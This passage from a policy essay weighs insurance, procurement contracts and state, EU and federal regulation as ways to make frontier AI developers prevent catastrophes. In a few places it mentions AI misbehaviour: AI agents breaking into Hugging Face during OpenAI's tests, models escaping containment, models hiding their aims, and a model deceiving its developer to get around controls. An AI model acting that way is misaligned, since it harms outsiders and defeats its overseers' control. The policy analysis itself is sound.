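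That narrow margin depends on the insurer being able to see the safeguard and judge its effect. A mutual would have the expertise, but the companies it inspects would own it. They might prefer low premiums and lenient inspections, which is presumably one reason Trout wants the mutual to have a high rating for financial strength. They would also have to trust it with details of their weaknesses, even though their rivals would be part-owners.

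#### Insurance above the developer's own assets

Weil would require developers to insure against losses that insurers can cover, and would use punitive damages after near misses to charge them for the risk of uninsurable losses. Trout notes that Weil would prefer the insurance to pay only after the developer had spent all its own assets.

A $10 billion accident would use up both the developer's $5 billion of assets and its $2 billion of insurance, so it makes no difference whether the developer or its insurer pays first. But if the damage were $2 billion, an insurer that paid first would pay all of it, while under Weil's plan the developer would, which makes the plan work like a very large deductible.

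The plan suits small developers best. A company worth more than a trillion dollars would almost never exhaust its assets, so its insurer would expect to pay almost nothing and have little reason to inspect it. Trout's mandate would bring an inspector into the largest companies, though $2 billion is a small sum to them.

#### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also pass part of a risk to investors. Suppose an insurer sells $500 million of catastrophe bonds that cover AI accidents. If no accident occurs, the investors get their money back with extra interest. If one does, some or all of the $500 million pays claims. The money sits in a trust from the start, so the investors cannot default.

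The price would also indicate how likely investors think a loss is. If they wanted an extra $10 million a year to put the $500 million at risk, they would probably believe that the yearly chance of losing it was no more than about 2%. Some researchers hope that such prices could combine what many people know about AI's dangers.

Trout and colleagues are doubtful about such bonds, because investors know much less than developers do, and someone would still have to inspect the developer before anyone could price the bond. Such cover is also expensive and makes up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. Bonds could add money to a scheme that already had good inspectors, but they could not replace the inspectors.

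#### The state as insurer

Private insurance of any kind runs out well before the largest losses. Trout proposed in 2024 that the government act as insurer of last resort for those losses and charge developers a fee each time they train a model above a certain size. If training created a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss, the fee would be $10 million. Developers would pay before any accident, so the scheme would not depend on near misses, unlike Weil's punitive damages.

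A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts would estimate the odds in a regular survey. Developers would have to take part in the survey, although they would have a reason to understate the danger. To counter this, Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when setting its fee, fining companies that collude and making sure that most respondents are independent.

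The survey would pay people for good answers by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share of people who gave the answer ÷ predicted share).

Suppose the question is whether a disaster is more likely than one in 1,000. People predict on average that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each "yes" scores log(40 ÷ 25), or about 0.47, and each "no" scores log(60 ÷ 75), or about −0.22. The method works because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Someone who believes "yes" therefore expects more people to say yes than the average prediction.

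The method rewards experts for giving honest estimates, but those estimates can still be wrong, and nobody could check them against a record of disasters. Trout accepts that the method needs more tests.

It is also unclear how a careful developer would earn a lower fee. Trout criticises the government's former fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power and so did not reward other precautions. But Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing used in training, and the sample survey question is about how dangerous a model of a given size would be. A developer that installed the $20 million safeguard would pay the same as one that did not. Individual fees, which Trout mentions, could solve this problem, but the experts would then need to know what precautions each company takes.

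The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many supporters. Each project would receive a total equal to the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. This would reward developers for funding research that helps all of them, which competition otherwise discourages.

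A state insurer could also make companies less careful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that taxpayers could end up bearing the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout and colleagues reply that governments already bear this risk, because they cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster. An explicit promise to help would at least let governments demand fees and security measures in return. This is a good argument for charging developers, but only if the government sets the fee high enough and resists pressure to lower it.

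For human extinction, the scheme's fee would act as a tax on dangerous training rather than as insurance, since nobody would be left to compensate.

### Do the same precautions prevent larger disasters?

Private insurance could still reduce uninsurable risks if the precautions that prevent a $10 billion accident also prevented a much worse one. Trout argues that reducing insurable risks should reduce uninsurable ones to the extent that the two are correlated, but does not test how strong the correlation is. Even a strong correlation would not be enough, because two dangers can both grow as models become more capable and still need different precautions.

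The claim is most convincing for model security. Access controls that stop a criminal from stealing a model also make theft harder for a terrorist group. Containment during testing prevents escapes of any size. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would have good reason to insist on both measures.

Even here, insurers might require too few precautions. Security that can stop ordinary thieves costs much less than security that can stop a foreign intelligence service. A test environment that contains today's models might not contain a more capable one.

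There is less overlap when the larger danger needs its own precaution. Suppose an insurer with a $2 billion limit can support only one of two safeguards. One cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident by 0.3 percentage points, and the other cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points.

| | Expected harm prevented each year | Expected saving for the insurer |
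|---|---|---|
| First safeguard | $6 million | $6 million |
| Second safeguard | $100 million | $20,000 |

The insurer would choose the first safeguard, although the second prevents far more harm. Research on whether a model is hiding its aims may be like the second, because a model that hides its aims might lead to no claims before the catastrophe. The same may be true of work to stop terrorists from using models to design pathogens.

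Like a judgment-proof developer, an insurer has no direct reason to limit damage beyond the amount it would have to pay. American nuclear insurers would lose $500 million whether an accident cost $10 billion or $200 billion. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to add protection against extreme accidents. Insurers may have wanted those measures too, but they had little money at stake in damage above their limit.

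### No mandate yet

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have required frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. The European Parliament asked in October 2020 for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission left this requirement out of the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 and later withdrew.

In the United States, the liability bills before Congress would create more claims for insurance to cover. A system like the one for nuclear power, which caps liability and uses public money to cover losses above the cap, looks unlikely for now because Treasury Secretary Bessent has ruled out the government acting as a "liability shield". Compulsory insurance without a cap or a backstop would be compatible with that position, but insurers would probably charge more for it.

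## How buyers' contract rules pass safety demands to developers

A large buyer can demand safety from its suppliers without a new law by refusing to buy from any AI developer that lacks a particular test, certificate, insurance policy or reporting procedure. A developer that wants the contract must meet the condition, and may find it cheaper to build the safeguard for all its customers than to maintain two versions of its product.

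In the running example, customers who considered only their own losses would pay at most $1.5 million a year for the $20 million safeguard. A contract rule can do more because it puts the developer's whole profit from a buyer at risk. If a government department's contracts earn the developer $30 million a year in profit and the department insists on the safeguard, the developer is $10 million a year better off installing it than losing the contracts. Five buyers who each bring in $6 million a year in profit would have the same effect if they all insisted on it.

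The threat works only if the buyer is willing to give up the purchase. If no rival has the safeguard either, the department would have to do without the AI. It might also have to pay more, since the developer would try to recover its costs.

A developer can sometimes satisfy one buyer without changing what it sells to everyone else. Anthropic, for example, makes separate "Claude Gov" models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department, the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

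### From entry conditions to liability caps

Some rules limit who may bid. American agencies can normally use a cloud service only after the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has checked its security and authorised it. Claude received authorisation at FedRAMP's highest level in June 2025. For classified projects, Anthropic also needed a security clearance, which took 18 months of vetting.

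A buyer can check a developer's security more cheaply with a questionnaire, which might ask who can reach the developer's models and how it encrypts data. But cyber insurers found that a truthful answer on a form can hide a serious gap, so a careful buyer will ask for an outside audit or test the product. The Defense Department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its behaviour with that of other models and people. These tests can show whether a model does the department's work well but may show little about how it could harm outsiders.

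Not every agency can run such tests. Trout and colleagues want governments to recognise effective private standards in their purchasing requirements, which would let many buyers rely on one audit.

An **indemnity** is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic both included one covering customers for certain intellectual property claims. Such an indemnity gives the developer no reason to prevent a model from escaping from a test, because no customer is involved.

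A **liability cap** has the opposite effect. The same standard terms limited most other claims to about what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If a business paid $2 million a year for a coding agent that caused $50 million of damage to its systems, the business could recover at most 4% of its loss under that cap.

A liability cap does not bind outsiders, who never signed the contract. The hospital in the earlier example could still sue the developer for the full amount. But if an outsider sues the deployer instead, the cap may stop the deployer from recovering most of the money from the developer. Large buyers can negotiate a higher cap, but small ones usually have to accept the standard terms.

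Contracts can also reach companies that the buyer never deals with. A **flow-down clause** makes the main contractor impose the buyer's rules on its subcontractors. If a consulting firm uses a developer's model to build a chatbot for an agency, the clause can oblige the developer to follow rules it never negotiated. In 2026, suppliers fought hard over which subcontractors these clauses should cover.

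### What American agencies ask for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In April 2025 it replaced the Biden administration's guidance with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which directs agencies to encourage competition and avoid depending on a single supplier. A companion memorandum on agencies' use of AI requires safeguards for "high-impact" systems, meaning those whose output largely determines decisions that affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, have people oversee it and let those affected appeal.

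OMB published a third memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), in December. It carries out a presidential order against "woke AI" and calls for language models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory rules for its own contracts in May. Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum lets suppliers evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts. According to Digital Policy Alert, the memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

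The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since written an AI clause for its own contracts. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from the agency's regulations, and a formal rule is supposed to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone from the final text. Suppliers must instead make reasonable efforts to ensure that their models give factual answers and indicate uncertainty.

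The table sets out the main terms in the GSA clause and the April 2025 memorandum on using AI.

| Term | Whom it mainly protects | Could it reduce catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers must safeguard government data | The agency | Only indirectly, if the same security also protects the model |
| Suppliers must report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours | The agency | Rarely |
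| Suppliers must report weaker guardrails, greater bias or worse performance within seven days | The agency, and perhaps others who use or are exposed to the same model | Possibly, if the agency acts on the report |
| The government may test a model for safety and suspend its use at any time | The agency and people affected by its work | Only if the agency tests for dangerous abilities |
| Agencies must test high-impact systems, keep people in oversight and allow appeals | The public | Only if the agency's own use is the source of danger |

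None of these terms expressly requires a developer to prevent catastrophes. The duty to report weaker guardrails comes closest, because it gives developers a reason to record how each update changes a model's behaviour. But developers need only report material changes, and they may do so after making them. The clause also gives the public no right to see the reports.

The government can punish a supplier by ending its contract. A supplier that loses an order through its own fault pays towards removing its system, but the clause caps this payment at 25% of the order's value, or $2.5 million on a $10 million order. Losing the business will often matter more to the supplier than the payment.

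The flow-down rules in the final clause apply only to subcontractors that handle government data, which leaves out some developers. If a contractor downloads a model whose weights are public and runs it on its own servers, the company that trained the model never handles the agency's data, so it has no duties under the clause. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, had called imposing these duties on such developers unworkable. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

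That principle makes sense for protecting an agency's files, since a company that never receives the files can't leak them. It makes less sense for preventing harm by the model itself, because the developer is best placed to correct the model. The main contractor must still use its "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, but it can't retrain another company's model.

Some governments outside Washington ask for more. The European Union's model contract clauses for public buyers, revised in 2025, require suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, though public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses. California has begun setting up a certification framework for companies that sell AI to the state. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects standards like these to influence the wider market, but it gives no measurement of this effect.

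### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

Buyers can also press developers to remove safeguards, sometimes for good reason. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model suitable for its needs.

A far more serious dispute led the Defense Department to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026. Congress created this label to keep saboteurs and spies out of sensitive military systems. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 and gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

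That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it.

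Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including any unrelated to the military.

#### What each side said

Anthropic said its training and testing had not made Claude safe enough for either use. An autonomous weapon could make a grave mistake, and existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. The company accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers.

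The department argued that a supplier should not restrict the armed forces beyond what the law requires. Under Secretary Emil Michael also accused Anthropic of seeking a role in approving operations. He later said that its leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. In court, the department argued instead that Anthropic could supply a sabotaged update.

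#### How the dispute stands

The department had issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California District Court ruled one designation unlawful, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced in February. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on the department's systems. But she confirmed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

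A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary. The Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

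On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

#### Purchasing power against a supplier's limits

It is undisputed that the department used its purchasing power against the two restrictions, which Anthropic had set on safety grounds. It demanded that Anthropic drop them and threatened to exclude the company if it refused. Many of the people the restrictions were meant to protect, such as Americans under surveillance, were third parties.

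The courts disagreed about the designations, but their rulings do not settle who should set such limits. A democratic government has a strong claim to decide how its armed forces use a tool, and a supplier's veto could put soldiers at risk. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. If the law does not yet address what a technology can do, a promise to use it lawfully may also protect outsiders less than the developer's own rules.

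The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude, so dropping them might have changed less in practice than the dispute suggests. The dispute could have a larger effect on other developers. Anthropic estimated, in evidence the government did not rebut, that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The surviving designation is narrower, but a developer that sees a rival lose defence work has a reason not to propose similar limits.

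The Defense Department and GSA give developers different incentives. GSA wants to know when a supplier weakens a model's guardrails, while the Defense Department wants suppliers to remove their own restrictions on lawful use. GSA's clause also overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause stops developers from using their standard terms to escape the government's safety rules, but could also override a usage policy that protects outsiders.

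### What security certificates achieved

The government has much longer experience of making suppliers prove that their computers are secure. FedRAMP, which began in 2011, lets agencies reuse one security review of a cloud service instead of each repeating it. Cloud companies responded to the demand, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that authorisations through the programme rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019.

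But 15 of the 24 agencies in the audit said they did not always use the programme, and one was using 90 cloud services that the programme had not authorised. A purchasing rule is much weaker if suppliers can find officials who will ignore it. The number of authorisations also doesn't measure how many break-ins the programme prevented.

From the end of 2017, defence contractors that handled certain sensitive information had to meet a set of security requirements, but they mostly vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the Defense Department announced plans for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which would make many of them pass an outside assessment. The requirement did not begin appearing in new contracts until November 2025.

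In 2024 the department estimated that an outside assessment at the middle of three levels would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. The estimate left out the cost of the security measures themselves, because the company should already have had them. A frontier developer could easily pay that, but it might discourage a small business that wants to build an AI tool for the military.

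The delay is more worrying for AI because models change several times a year. A certificate that took six years to introduce could test for outdated dangers. GSA went from a first draft of its AI clause to a usable policy in about seven months, partly by postponing the formal rule, which also makes the clause easier to withdraw.

Both programmes mainly protect the buyer's information. Some of their controls, such as limits on who can access a system, would also make a model harder to steal. But a thief needs only one copy of the model, and the developer may keep copies on research computers that the government's reviewers never examine.

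### Outsiders and models still in testing

Buyers protect outsiders mainly when they would otherwise be held responsible for the harm. A hospital whose patients can sue it has a reason to demand that a diagnostic model be safe. OMB requires agencies to protect people affected by their high-impact systems. Neither the hospital nor an agency has much reason to pay to prevent a model it does not use from attacking a stranger.

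Most contract rules also apply only once the supplier delivers something. GSA's clause covers AI the government buys and generally leaves out tools a contractor uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of OpenAI's own tests, so the clause would probably not have covered them even if it had been in force. For the same reason, it would not make a developer install the safeguard in the running example.

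Buyers can set conditions that go beyond the products they buy if the law requires them to. A 2018 law bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even if the equipment is unrelated to the government's work. Congress could similarly require agencies to buy only from developers that isolate and monitor all their models during testing. If a developer's combined profit from federal contracts exceeded $20 million a year, it would have a reason to isolate and monitor its models in every test. Agencies would still need a way to inspect models they had not bought.

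## How regulation becomes a condition of release

A regulator can demand a safeguard without being the developer's customer, insurer or victim. Before anyone gets hurt, it can order every frontier developer to isolate and monitor its models during testing. But it has to know which safeguard to ask for, and then find out whether the developer has installed it.

### When rules do better than lawsuits

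Shavell, who analysed judgment-proof companies, also studied when safety rules work better than lawsuits. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

The first point favours lawsuits, since developers know more about their own systems than officials do. A regulator might demand an expensive test that reveals little and fail to require the isolation that would have prevented an accident. But the developer's advantage is smaller for the most extreme risks, because no company has seen its own model cause a catastrophe and governments hold classified knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons.

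Developers' limited ability to pay for harm is a reason to favour rules over liability. No developer could pay for a catastrophe as costly as COVID-19, but to obey a rule it only has to pay for the precaution. In the running example, the safeguard costs $20 million a year whether it prevents a $10 billion accident or a $16 trillion one.

Developers might also avoid being sued, especially if nobody can trace the harm to an AI model. This problem is worse for misuse than for accidents, because an attack by a developer's own agents is easier to trace.

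Lawsuits cost little in years without accidents, while a regulator has to pay for inspections of careful and careless companies alike. But there are only a few frontier developers to inspect. An agency that cost $200 million a year would be worth its cost if it reduced the yearly chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe by one in 80,000.

Rules therefore look better than lawsuits for AI catastrophes on every point except knowledge, and officials' lack of it also makes good rules hard to write. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither method is always better and that using both generally helps. A rule can require the precautions that officials know about, while liability encourages those that only the developer knows about. The combination works only if victims can still sue a company that has followed the rules, and some AI proposals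 would prevent such suits.

### What the state laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill called SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the change as a deliberate move from liability towards transparency. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

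SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework before release. The framework must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, what it will do if it finds one, how it protects its models from theft and how it responds to incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses only internally, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from that use. By covering internal use, SB 53 reaches further than products liability and most buyers' contracts.

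When releasing a model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

**After release**, the developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Losing control of a model counts if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that only costs another company money might not qualify. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

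New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

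#### Publishing a risk and reducing it

Most of these duties are about publishing or reporting. SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk or list the safeguards a developer must have. A company whose framework never mentions the $20 million safeguard can leave it out and still obey the law.

The law does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises the safeguard and then skips it could face a fine. This makes a voluntary promise more credible but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

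New York came closer to limiting risk directly. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban.

Publishing information can still make developers safer indirectly. Without a settled standard of care, a court could compare a developer's precautions with those in rival developers' published frameworks. Schwarcz and Wolff expect incident reports to help governments and insurers learn which safeguards work. But they accept that regulators find it as hard as insurers do to decide which safeguards to require.

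### What Europe adds

The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty to reduce risk. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the strictest cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

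The Act states these duties briefly, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. A company that signs the code promises to decide in advance how much risk it will accept and not to release a model that exceeds that level. It sends the Commission a report on the model's risks and safeguards around the time of release. It must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Deadlines for reporting a serious incident range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

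The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. Signatories decide what level of risk is acceptable, though the Commission can challenge their decision.

It is unclear whether these rules cover accidents during testing, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this exemption puts the 2026 break-ins beyond the Act's reach. A developer could use the same argument against a demand for the $20 million safeguard. The Commission may soon test whether the exemption applies. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg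 report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

### How much it costs to break the rules

A company that considers only money will obey a rule if obeying costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The table compares the largest fines with that revenue and shows how likely a fine would have to be for the $20 million safeguard to cost less than breaking the rule once, supposing the law required the safeguard.

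| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $50 billion | Chance of a fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | Even a certain fine would be too small |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.002% to 0.006% | Even a certain fine would be too small |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million over a year | 0.7% | About 5.5% a year |
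| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion | 3% | About 1.3% a year |

Schwarcz and Wolff point out that SB 53's $1 million limit applies even to an incident that kills more than 50 people. The limit restricts what the state can collect, but victims can still sue for their losses. A developer might also obey the law to avoid bad publicity, or because victims could use a broken promise against it in court. Still, the state fines alone would not make a large company buy an expensive safeguard.

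A regulator that can delay a release has a much stronger threat. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, each week of delay would cost the developer about $190 million in revenue, more than nine times the yearly cost of the safeguard. The Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market since 2 August 2026 (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). California's law grants no comparable power.

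### Have the laws changed what developers do?

Some evidence suggests that the laws have affected what developers publish, but very little suggests that they have affected testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, more than a year before SB 53. The law could not have caused them to start, though it now stops them from quietly abandoning the practice. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, but the new document does not mean that the company added any precautions.

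Critics can also cite the law when they think a developer has not followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, such a complaint would have been about a broken promise that carried no fine.

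Developers sometimes delay models for safety reasons, but the one prominent recent case does not show that a law caused the delay. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests. SB 53 may have made those standards harder to ignore, but the company may equally have feared another accident or more bad press.

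The evidence on the other laws is mostly stated intentions. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and a signature on the European code shows only what a company has agreed to do. No published study appears to have compared developers' testing before and after any of these laws took effect.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure but a weaker one for requiring nothing more, since a developer can describe a serious risk accurately and still do nothing about it.

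### Washington's voluntary agreements

No federal law yet makes a safety test or safeguard a general condition of releasing a frontier model. The Trump administration has relied on agreements with the companies, and Congress is considering two sets of compulsory rules.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Invites developers to give the government early access to certain models | In force, but voluntary for developers |
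| Industry accord of 29 September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls, audits and board oversight | Signed, but voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Requires safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits | Before a House committee since July |
| Senate draft | Imposes a duty of care and lets the government block unsafe models | Negotiations stalled in late September |

#### The June order

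The June order is mainly about models that could help with cyberattacks. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), it sets up classified tests of their abilities and lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other "trusted partners". These partners use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

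Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, so officials who find a danger cannot stop the release. The order could still have some legal effect if most developers take part, because courts give weight to industry custom. A company that refused to give the government early access and then caused harm might find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

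#### The September accord

The accord followed the break-ins by AI agents. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems behave as the designers intended, and to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). They also promised board oversight (Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026)).

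The promise about hacking resembles the $20 million safeguard more than anything in SB 53 does, because it concerns a particular kind of accident whose victims would mostly be outsiders. But breaking it carries no fine. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves". Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but named no members.

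The same day, Trump issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors revised the parts on frontier models and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act.

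The bill uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California and adds duties as developers get larger. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework. The largest would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that checks their risk management. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

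The FRONTIER Act would do more than the state laws to make safety a condition of release. Its fines would grow with each day a violation continues. It would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a catastrophe is imminent, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That power might stop a model that officials already knew to be dangerous, but it would not require a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

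Reactions have improved since June. A press release on Capitol Releases reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the draft but endorsed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is more guarded. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The Senate proposal could go further. Its negotiators want a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a developer could challenge the decision in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might also be able to ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators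 Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

A duty of this kind could cover the $20 million safeguard even if no official had thought of it, because the developer would have to justify leaving it out. But as with negligence, someone would have to decide what counts as reasonable. The senators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September. On 29 September Ted Cruz, the committee chair, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Like the liability bills, both proposals would have to start again in the new Congress in January.

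#### Overriding the states

Both efforts would replace at least some state law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could have displaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would not have displaced rules on how people use AI or laws of general application, presumably including ordinary negligence law.

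Trahan's office said the draft would have "federalized" the three frontier laws while still letting state attorneys general enforce the standards (Roll Call, 2026). The FRONTIER Act narrows the override. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

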